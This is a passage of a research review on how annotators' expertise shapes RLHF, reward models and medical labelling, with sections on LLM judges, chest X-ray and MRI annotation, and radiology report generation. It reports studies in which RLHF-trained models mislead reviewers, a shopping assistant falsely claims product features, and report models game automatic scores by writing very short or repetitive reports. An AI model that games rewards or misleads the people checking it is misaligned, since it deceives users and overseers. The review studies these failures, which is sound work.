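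There is some evidence of such a preference outside law. Jha ran three LLM judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

The lean is small compared with the effect of answer order. Swapping the two answers reversed the judges' choice in between 24% and 45% of comparisons. The figures above exclude those reversed comparisons. Including them shrinks the gaps to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly different from zero. All three judges leaned the same way under both methods, but a developer choosing a judge should probably worry about answer order first.

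Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a larger gap in two health fields. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answers in dietetics, and ten clinical psychologists did so in mental health. Ten lay people also chose the better answers in each field. GPT-4 was the LLM judge.

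| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| LLM judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

These specialists were qualified in the field they were judging, so this is better evidence for clinical work than MultiPref, but the sample is small. The judge's agreement figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the team had compared one verdict for each of 25 questions. In that case, in dietetics the judge agreed with lay people on only four more questions than with specialists, and in mental health on five more. The paper reports a *P* value below .0001, which would be hard to reach with so few questions unless the test counted each person's ratings separately.

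The study also does not report how often lay people agreed with specialists. If the figures come from single verdicts, the two groups could have agreed on anywhere from 11 to 21 of the 25 dietetics questions.

The written explanations give a better idea of what GPT-4 missed as a judge. A psychologist objected to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian thought an answer failed to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists often preferred short answers that a patient could follow.

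Szymanski and colleagues suggest that LLM judges side with lay people because RLHF trained them largely on lay people's preferences. Jha raises a similar possibility, but he doesn't know what preference data his judges were trained on, and neither he nor Szymanski's team tested the idea. When Szymanski and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist, its agreement with the specialists rose by 4 percentage points in both fields but remained well below the specialists' agreement with one another.

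## How training turns missed errors into confident ones

If reviewers often miss the same kind of error, training can make a model commit it more often. The size of the increase depends on how often reviewers catch the error and how they choose between answers when they miss it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model has written two answers to a question about a drug interaction. Answer A is right but hedged, and answer B is wrong but confident. Reviewers notice B's error with probability *d*, and those who notice it pick A. The others have only style to go on, and pick B with probability *c*. B therefore wins with probability

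$$P = (1-d)\,c$$

Suppose *c* is 0.8. Reviewers who catch 20% of such errors will prefer B 64% of the time, and reviewers who catch 60% will prefer it 32% of the time. Training rewards the error when reviewers catch less than 37.5% of such errors, because they then prefer B more than half the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns each percentage into a gap between the two answers' scores:

$$r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

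A 64% preference puts B 0.58 ahead, and a 32% preference puts it 0.75 behind. Training can magnify such small gaps a great deal. The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point usually measures how far the model has moved by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a strength, β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The odds of B against A therefore change by a factor of

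$$e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta} = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a 64% preference multiplies the odds of B by about 315. The last column below shows the result for a model that chose B over A 10% of the time before training.

| Errors caught (*d*) | B preferred (*P*) | B's lead in score | Change in the odds of B | B chosen after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 | × 315 | 97% |
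| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | none | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | ÷ 58 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 32% | −0.75 | ÷ 1,900 | under 0.01% |

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and the factor depends heavily on β. With β at 1, a 64% preference would multiply the odds by only 1.8. But the direction of the change depends only on whether most reviewers prefer B.

B wins only if reviewers who miss the error also tend to prefer the confident answer. If they choose at random, *c* is 0.5 and B can never get more than half the votes. Even if they always choose the confident answer, B wins only when reviewers catch fewer than half of such errors. Lay raters in the *MedHalu* experiment caught between 47% and 59% of wrong answers, so with *c* at 0.8 they would on average vote against B.

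That average may be misleading, because some errors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another. They catch half overall, but training nearly eliminates the first kind and multiplies the odds of the second by about 12,600. Most of the errors left after training are then ones that reviewers miss.

Better reviewers may not prevent overconfidence either. Suppose two answers contain the same error and only one hedges. Reviewers who catch the error 60% of the time, and pick at random when they do because both answers are wrong, will still prefer the confident answer 62% of the time. Training on those preferences multiplies the odds of the confident answer by about 134. To prevent this, specialists would have to deliberately favour the hedged answer when both are wrong, and annotation guidelines could include that instruction.

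### Whether people and reward models prefer confidence

Most of this depends on *c* being above 0.5. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive text than for cautious text.

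Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. A confident tone may have raised the quality ratings, but good answers may simply sound more assured. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were an imperfect reference standard. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also suggests that confident wording influences people, since its participants relied too often on answers worded with certainty in every language tested. Neither result gives a value of *c* for specialists judging answers in their own field.

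Reward models show a similar preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from the original RewardBench test and attached a random confidence score to each. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave more reward to the one with the higher stated confidence, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

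Newer reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects include clinical knowledge and professional law. The first column of results covers the comparison between A and B from the worked example.

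| Reward model | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one | Same, after correction | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 73% | 2% | 47% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 57% | 81% | 28% | 80% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 56% | 80% | 6% | 70% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 31% | 78% | 3% | 83% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 46% | 51% | 38% | 49% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one in more than half of cases. When both answers were wrong, it almost always scored the unhedged one higher.

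To correct this, Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The method worked less well when answers were labelled as low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it weakened the link between the label and correctness in the two Llama-based reward models, which had been the best calibrated of the five.

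Neither team traced the preference for confidence to the people who labelled the training data. Crowdworkers' taste for assertive text is a plausible source, but a reward model could also learn the preference from pairs in which the more confident answer was actually better.

### Whether training passes the preference on

A biased reward model does harm only if the language model learns to exploit the bias. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after RLHF or DPO. The scores were fairly spread out beforehand but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. In the team's own training runs, standard RLHF generally made models more accurate but worsened their calibration.

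A more recent experiment found no such effect from plain RLHF. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that strongly penalized hedging in the table above. The language model's average stated confidence stayed at 0.80, and its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 56%. One likely reason is that Leng's team started with models that had not been through RLHF, while Lamparth's team started with a finished chat model, which may already have gained most of the confident tone that training against the reward model could produce.

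In the same experiment, subtracting reward for long answers was enough to cause overconfidence too. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170. Stated confidence rose to 0.84, while trivia accuracy fell to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both changes.

Hedges make answers longer, so penalizing length discourages them. The dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study often preferred short answers. If a hospital followed their preference and rewarded brevity in training, its model could give fewer warnings about uncertainty.

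### Training against reviewers who cannot check

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five reviewers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and no one judged the same question twice.

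The team tried two reward models for reading. One was trained on people's judgements of this task, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The team chose this rule after a pilot in which reviewers ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward imitates a reviewer who checks only the obvious cases.

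| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate rose even though it was measured only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The reviewers also put in no less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on reading-task answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. On the reading task, they also marked more wrong answers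 as correct with 100% confidence after training.

The team then trained on true correctness, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Accuracy rose, and reviewers' false positive rate increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that most of the harm came from errors that the imperfect rewards did not detect. It also fits the worked example, in which training removes the errors that the reward can detect and leaves the rest.

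In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found in the code that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passages, and that the language model was given only the opening of each one. By GPT-4o's estimate, the opening was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. With so little text, the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had little basis for judging its answers.

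Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked for reasoning before the answer. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human reviewers. They report that Wen's team considers the missing information a deliberate part of the design, because real reviewers often lack time to check long sources.

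A reward model without access to the passage is like an annotator who doesn't know enough to check the answer, and the original experiment shows what training against such an annotator can do. But it is an extreme case, because lay raters do catch some errors, so the jump from 41.0% to 65.1% does not estimate the effect of hiring them. The repeat run is encouraging because a reward model built on ordinary users' preferences improved accuracy once it could compare each answer with the source.

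In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models trained to please users who couldn't check what they were told. An assistant based on Llama 3 8B helped shoppers choose between products, and the shoppers could see only the price. In some cases, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had a feature the shopper wanted, such as 5G support. In others it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest the assistant had no information about it.

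When the assistant had no information about a feature, the share of responses claiming the feature was present rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% afterwards, while the share presenting its status as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

This is the clearest case of training replacing admitted uncertainty with confident error. Missing text can't fully explain the change, because false claims also rose when the assistant had the right information. The team's estimates of what the model internally treated as true suggested that it still represented the products no less accurately than before, but was less likely to report that information. A language model classified the claims, but classification mistakes are unlikely to explain changes this large.

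However, the shoppers were more like a chatbot's users than paid annotators. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference, and accept that training on user feedback has caused real products to mislead people. The result therefore applies most directly to a health chatbot that learns from patients' satisfaction ratings. The effect is probably smaller when a company pays lay raters to look for errors.

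### Confident errors in current models

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but a reader could not rely on hedging to tell wrong answers from right ones, because 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged answers were wrong.

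The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, against 34.0% of general ones. "Specialist" is a loose label here, because more than half of those questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and only two were about law. The researchers also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The study shows that unhedged errors remain common in these models, but it did not compare models before and after training on human preferences (RLHF), so it can't show how many of those errors the training caused.

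### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of hoping that annotators will reward appropriate doubt, developers can put it into the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model states its confidence, *q*, along with each answer. It earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (the Brier score). The reward is then

$$1-(1-q)^2 \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad -q^2 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

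When a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, stating 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% earns 0.40, so overstating confidence lowers the reward. Across several datasets, training with this reward improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness made calibration worse.

The point for a right answer is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Honest 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average, while a knowingly wrong answer given with close to zero confidence earns almost 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. When a right answer earns one point, the weight on the squared gap between confidence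 and correctness must not exceed 1. Under unsuitable rewards, models trained on practical datasets sometimes learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

Calibration rewards require knowing which answers are right, so medicine and law still need specialists. If lay raters judged the answers instead, the model would learn to predict their approval. Suppose they accept every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. On questions the model gets right 60% of the time, they would approve 76% of its answers, and the reward would teach it to state 76% confidence. It would look well calibrated in any test that used the same raters.

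Leng and colleagues' method needs only preference pairs. It retrains the reward model to favour high confidence in the answers annotators preferred and low confidence in those they rejected. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced calibration error on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. But the method treats the preferred answer as the right one, so if most annotators preferred the wrong drug dose, it would train the model to be confident in that dose.

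### The experiment that would settle it

None of these training experiments used clinical or legal questions in RLHF, and none varied the annotators' expertise. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study reviewers of differing ability. The study's time limits are a poor stand-in for a lack of expertise. A teacher who misses an error about a story with three minutes to check might find it with thirty, but a lay rater who has never heard of tazobactam might not think to check what it does.

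A direct test could begin with a language model that has not been through RLHF. The model would write pairs of answers to several thousand questions in one field, such as the use of blood thinners. Specialists in that field, doctors from other fields and lay raters would judge every pair, with the same instructions, time limit and access to reference works. Researchers would train one reward model on each group's choices, and one copy of the language model against each reward model. They would repeat the whole process several times, because training runs differ by chance.

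A fourth copy of the model would show whether lay raters' mistakes are random or systematic. It would learn from the specialists' choices, after reversing at random as many of them as the lay raters had disagreed with. If the copy trained on the lay raters' choices made more confident errors than the fourth copy, the cause would be a bias the lay raters share.

Specialists who had taken no part in the training would provide reference answers for a new set of questions. Each copy and the original model would answer the questions and state their confidence. Researchers could then compare accuracy, calibration and the number of confident errors. They could run the same test in law with eviction lawyers, tax lawyers and lay people. If the copies were equally accurate but the one trained by lay raters was more overconfident, a developer might keep the lay raters and pay specialists only for the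 reference answers needed to correct the model's confidence.

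## Radiology: models trained on labels from radiologists and from others

At King's College Hospital in London, Benger, Wood and colleagues trained the same brain MRI classifier on a neuroradiologist's labels and, separately, on a neurologist's (*Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, 2023). The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.90 with the neuroradiologist's labels and 0.76 with the neurologist's, where 1 is perfect. The neurologist had ten years' clinical experience involving brain MRI and had trained for the labelling task for six months.

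The classifier detects whether a neuroradiologist's written report on a scan describes anything abnormal, and researchers can then use its output to label very large numbers of scans. The annotators in this comparison therefore read reports rather than images. This makes the gap more surprising, because neurologists read such reports in their daily work. Benger and colleagues suspect that specialist vocabulary partly explains it. One neuroradiologist might write "multiple microhaemorrhages", meaning several tiny bleeds, where another writes "multiple foci of SWI signal drop out".

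### What the F1 scores mean

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of reports flagged as abnormal that really are abnormal. Recall is the share of abnormal reports that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The team compared the classifiers with recall fixed at 90%. At that recall, an F1 score of 0.90 implies a precision of 90%, and a score of 0.76 implies about 66%. For every 100 abnormal reports, both versions would flag 90 and miss 10. The version trained on the neuroradiologist's labels would also flag 10 normal reports, and the version trained on the neurologist's labels would flag about 47. A hospital could make the second version stricter to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more abnormal scans. If the hospital used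 the classifier to decide which scans to read first, the missed scans would be read last.

A junior radiologist with three years of general radiology training also labelled reports, and the classifier trained on those labels scored 0.71. That classifier had the harder task of sorting reports into 12 categories, such as acute infarction and hydrocephalus. Its score is therefore not comparable with the other two, and is not evidence that the junior radiologist was a worse annotator than the neurologist.

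Each of these levels had only one annotator, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.76 could partly reflect differences between the two individuals. The test labels were a consensus among neuroradiologists on the same team, which may have favoured a colleague who shared their conventions. Benger and colleagues argue that finding even a few non-experts who perform worse would rule out using non-experts routinely. That seems too strong, since a project could test each annotator on reports with known answers and keep those who pass.

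The study is good evidence that one generalist doctor's labelling mistakes carried over into the trained model. It used supervised learning, not RLHF, and the team did not measure confidence.

Specialists' labels also missed findings. The team had neuroradiologists relabel 500 scans from the images and compared the results with labels taken from the reports. The report labels were 98.5% accurate at separating normal scans from abnormal ones, but they included only 69% of haemorrhages and 60% of lesions outside the brain. Radiologists often leave out findings that don't bear on the clinical question, such as one or two microbleeds in an ageing brain, and even a well-qualified annotator can't recover a finding that the report never mentions.

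### Experience and chest X-rays

Two studies of chest X-rays used more annotators, though neither trained a model. They offer evidence on whether less specialised people make more mistakes, but not on how those mistakes would affect a model.

Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, had five medical students, five radiology residents and five senior radiologists outline structures on 53 X-rays from an intensive care unit. The reference standard was a consensus outline by three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The team scored most outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

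The gap was largest for structures with blurred edges. For the hazy patches that pneumonia produces, students averaged 0.516 and senior radiologists 0.631. The groups were much closer for the heart and lungs. Multusch and colleagues recommend dividing the work along these lines, and a project could reasonably have students outline the lungs and senior radiologists outline the pneumonia.

Experience did not guarantee quality. The reader with by far the most years in practice was only average on most structures, and one resident ignored the instructions for outlining lungs and did far worse than the others. Even the senior radiologists' score of 0.631 is low, because an ordinary X-ray doesn't show clearly where a patch of pneumonia ends. Everyone also knew that all the patients had pneumonia, so the study measured how well people draw around a patch, not whether a student would have missed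 it.

In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) had six people in Copenhagen label the findings in 200 written reports. They compared these labels with those agreed by at least two of three radiologists, who had 14 to more than 30 years of specialised training. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients for findings that the reports described as present, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

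| Annotator | Experience | Match with the radiologists | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate radiologist | 6 years | 0.77 | 98 |
| Novice radiologist | 2 years | 0.71 | 76 |
| Medical student | About to graduate | 0.71 | 146 |
| Novice radiographer | 3 years | 0.65 | 135 |
| Physician outside radiology | 7 years | 0.64 | 99 |
| Experienced radiographer | 15 years | 0.57 | 232 |

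The student did as well as the novice radiologist and better than a physician with seven years in another specialty. The radiographer with 15 years' experience was the slowest and least accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that broad medical knowledge may prepare someone for this task better than deep knowledge of a different field.

Habit may explain part of the ranking. The experienced radiographer recorded the absence of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) in 23 reports, while nobody else did so in more than four. Someone who has used a term in one way for 15 years may find a new labelling scheme harder to follow than a student does. But each role had only one person, so the ranking may reflect differences between the six individuals more than differences between their professions.

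### The case for crowds

The best argument for generalist annotators is that a project can afford many of them and combine their answers. Much of the evidence comes from images of skin lesions, where a biopsy can often establish the diagnosis.

*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) analysed answers from DiagnosUs, a phone app on which people compete for small daily prizes by labelling medical images. The 315 participants sorted skin lesions into seven types, with 20 seconds for each image. About 65% had no experience in dermatology, but more than half were medical students, so most were not laypeople. They received feedback on three quarters of the images and learned during the task.

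One person's answer was right 56.9% of the time. The most common answer among eight people was right 74.9% of the time, about the same as a single dermatologist's 74.7%. Using all 21 to 25 answers per image raised accuracy to 78.2%, and using only the seven participants with the best record on the practice images raised it slightly, to 80.3%. One author works for Centaur Labs, which runs the app, but laboratory analysis provided the reference standard for the cancers, so the result doesn't depend on the company's judgment of the correct answers.

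Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) used the same app to collect 139,731 ratings for *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*. Users judged whether a magnified image of a mole contained features such as dots or blood vessels. The team discarded the answers of anyone who scored below 83% on images where experts had agreed. The remaining users agreed with a simulated expert, built from several dermatologists' answers, with median kappas between 0.71 and 0.84. Pairs of dermatologists agreed less well with each other on some features, with a median kappa of 0.48 for dots.

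That comparison slightly favours the crowd, because a combined judgement is more consistent than one dermatologist's and therefore easier to match. The researchers had also simplified the task by merging 31 detailed features into broader ones, because experts had agreed so poorly on them, and dropping those that were still unreliable. Even so, a short test with known answers seems to have removed many of the weakest annotators.

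Kentley and colleagues also describe an earlier radiology study that trained a model. Expert labels for 340 sentences from radiology reports took six months to collect, while a crowd labelled 717 sentences in under two days. The classifier trained on the crowd's labels did better because it had more examples. This is consistent with the King's result, which compared people's labels on the same task without giving the generalist's side extra data. A hospital with a fixed budget may have to choose between a few hundred careful labels and many more rough ones, and for simple sentences the rough ones can produce a better model.

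Pooling also helped in Li and colleagues' study. The majority vote of all six annotators included 122 labels that did not match the radiologists', compared with 201 to 234 for each annotator alone. But the vote matched only 702 of the radiologists' labels, while the medical student alone matched 741. A majority vote discards correct findings that only one or two people notice.

### When voting makes labels worse

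The benefit of a vote depends on how often each voter is right. Suppose five people independently answer a yes-or-no question about a scan, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five people vote and each is right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

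| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Real collections of scans contain some questions that voters usually get right and others that they usually get wrong. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on 80% of scans, but only 40% of the time on the other 20%, which show something subtle. One person would label 64% of all the scans correctly, a majority vote of five people 73%, and a majority vote of 25 people 82%. On the subtle scans, however, the share of wrong labels would rise from 60% to 68% and then to 85%. Pooling votes reduces random errors but reinforces the errors voters share, so a model trained on the pooled labels would have more accurate data overall but a more consistent mistake to learn on the subtle scans.

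With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other. A crowd whose members are right 40% of the time can therefore still choose correctly if their mistakes are spread across the wrong answers. In Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood's data, the mistakes were concentrated on some wrong answers. Participants mistook ordinary moles for melanoma 13.8% of the time but for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin, only 3.9%.

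Accuracy levelled off at 78.2%, which also suggests that people made the same errors. If every image had been equally hard and the errors had been independent and spread across the wrong types, two dozen people who were each right 57% of the time would together have almost always chosen the right type, but they failed on more than a fifth of the images. Some of those lesions may be impossible to identify from a photograph, in which case a crowd of dermatologists would fail on them too.

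Errors shared by most annotators can be harder to detect in radiology. A biopsy can show that most of a crowd misjudged a mole, but the reference standard for a chest X-ray is often the consensus of two or three radiologists, so it can miss whatever they tend to overlook.

### Where report-writing models get their preferences

Classifiers assign labels from a fixed list. Newer models write a report from an X-ray, so developers can train them on preferences, much as they would a chatbot. Ideally, radiologists would choose between a model's drafts, but the review *Decoding large language models for radiology* finds that the amount of feedback this requires from them has so far hindered the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the field.

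Many developers use an automatic score instead. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write four draft reports for each of about 80,000 X-rays. They scored each draft against the radiologist's original report. The highest- and lowest-scoring drafts became a preference pair for DPO and similar methods. At two minutes per comparison, a radiologist would have needed about 2,700 hours to judge that many pairs.

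One of their two scores was GREEN, which uses a language model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors. The other was BERTScore, a general measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. With the weaker of the two models they tested, training with BERTScore produced better reports than training with GREEN, according to a separate tool that checks for 14 findings. This suggests that a more medical score is not always better for training.

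Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, also use automatic scores because rankings from radiologists can be too expensive. They treat each score as the priority of a different radiologist, such as fluency or clinical accuracy, and train one model to write reports for any mixture of these priorities. *MRScore* (2024) describes its reward model as trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but GPT-4's scores determined which report in each pair was preferred.

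Other methods create a bad report to pair with a good one. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) addressed one kind of confident error. Models given a single X-ray often write that something has worsened since an earlier scan, because the reports they learned from contain many such comparisons. The team used GPT-4 to remove references to earlier scans from nearly 20,000 real reports, then trained a model to prefer the edited versions.

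GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans. The trained model still produced 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines that mentioned an imaginary earlier scan. The method could tolerate this because any reference GPT-4 missed appeared in both versions of the report, so it didn't favour either.

In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) used another patient's report, picked at random, as the rejected report in each training pair. A radiologist with 15 years' experience compared 100 reports from before and after this training, preferring the trained model's report in 33 cases and the original model's in 7, and calling the rest ties.

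More detailed reports were not always better. One example that Samokhin and colleagues present as a success mentions a large right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and then a small to moderate one on the same side. The radiologist's report for that patient mentions neither. Training with a random report from another patient teaches a model to describe the X-ray it is given, but may not teach it which of two plausible findings is correct.

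Manufactured pairs can also contain errors in the preferred report. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), reviewers checked 70 pairs and judged the preferred report clinically correct in 62, wrong in 4 and uncertain in 4. They still considered nearly all the pairs usable, because the two reports in a pair differed mainly in one finding, and that difference was almost always right.

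These methods draw on specialist judgement, since radiologists wrote most of the original reports. But the score treats one radiologist's report as a complete and correct account of an X-ray. If chest radiologists leave out minor findings, as the King's neuroradiologists did, a model that correctly mentions one of them will lose points as if it had made the finding up.

### Very short reports and very long ones

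A model trained to raise an automatic score can do so without writing better reports, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same chest X-ray model with several rewards. RadGraph-F1 measures how many of the findings and relationships in a draft also appear in the radiologist's report. RadCliQ combines RadGraph-F1 with other measures and agrees more closely with radiologists' opinions than any one of them does. Higher is better for every score in the table.

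| Reward used in training | Average length (characters) | RadGraph-F1 | Accuracy on 14 findings (F1) | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 |

Rewarding the model for its RadGraph-F1 score cut the average report to 93 characters, or about 15 words. That score rose slightly, while the other scores in the table fell sharply. Gundersen and colleagues regard this as a strong sign of reward hacking. The model probably learned to include only statements that were likely to appear in the radiologist's report. Each sentence it kept might well be true, but a doctor who reads a 15-word report with no mention of a collapsed lung may assume that the lung is fine.

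The combined reward avoided this, and training on it produced a higher RadGraph-F1 score than training on a stricter version of RadGraph-F1. A reward that covers several aspects of a report is harder to satisfy with a single trick.

When Hein and colleagues selected the best version of a DPO-trained model by its GREEN score, its reports grew from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. They corrected for this by dividing the score by the report's length relative to the radiologist's whenever the model's report was longer. The best model under the corrected score averaged 68.7 words. A radiologist would probably have noticed the repetition at once, but in this study a radiologist marked up reports for only three cases, chosen after training.

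### What radiologists' own preferences have been used for

Researchers have collected radiologists' preferences mostly to test models and scores. In *CRIMSON* (2026), three cardiothoracic radiologists, who specialise in the heart and chest, rated two candidate reports in each of 100 cases. Their ratings showed which automatic scores agreed best with specialists. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), radiologists chose between original reports and AI reports that clinicians had corrected. Nobody judged a case whose report they had corrected.

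Other checks are very small. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), six physicians compared a model's reports with the original reports for ten X-rays, and their votes were nearly even. Ten X-rays are too few to tell whether the model makes rare but dangerous mistakes.

None of these projects trained a report-writing model on radiologists' own choices or compared such a model with one trained on other people's. The 100 cases in *CRIMSON* are far fewer than the roughly 33,000 prompts that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT. So far, developers of report-writing models have in practice chosen between automatic scores, and radiologists have reviewed only a few dozen results at the end.

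### Whether the reports show doubt

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) asked a version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, to write chest X-ray reports and state its confidence in each from 0 to 10. To measure calibration, they compared the stated confidence with each report's GREEN score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average gap was 0.642. Since the reports scored only about 0.26 on average, the model must have been stating confidence of around 90%.

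The team then trained the model to state its confidence more honestly. If *s* is the report's score and *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction, the reward is proportional to

$$s \ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

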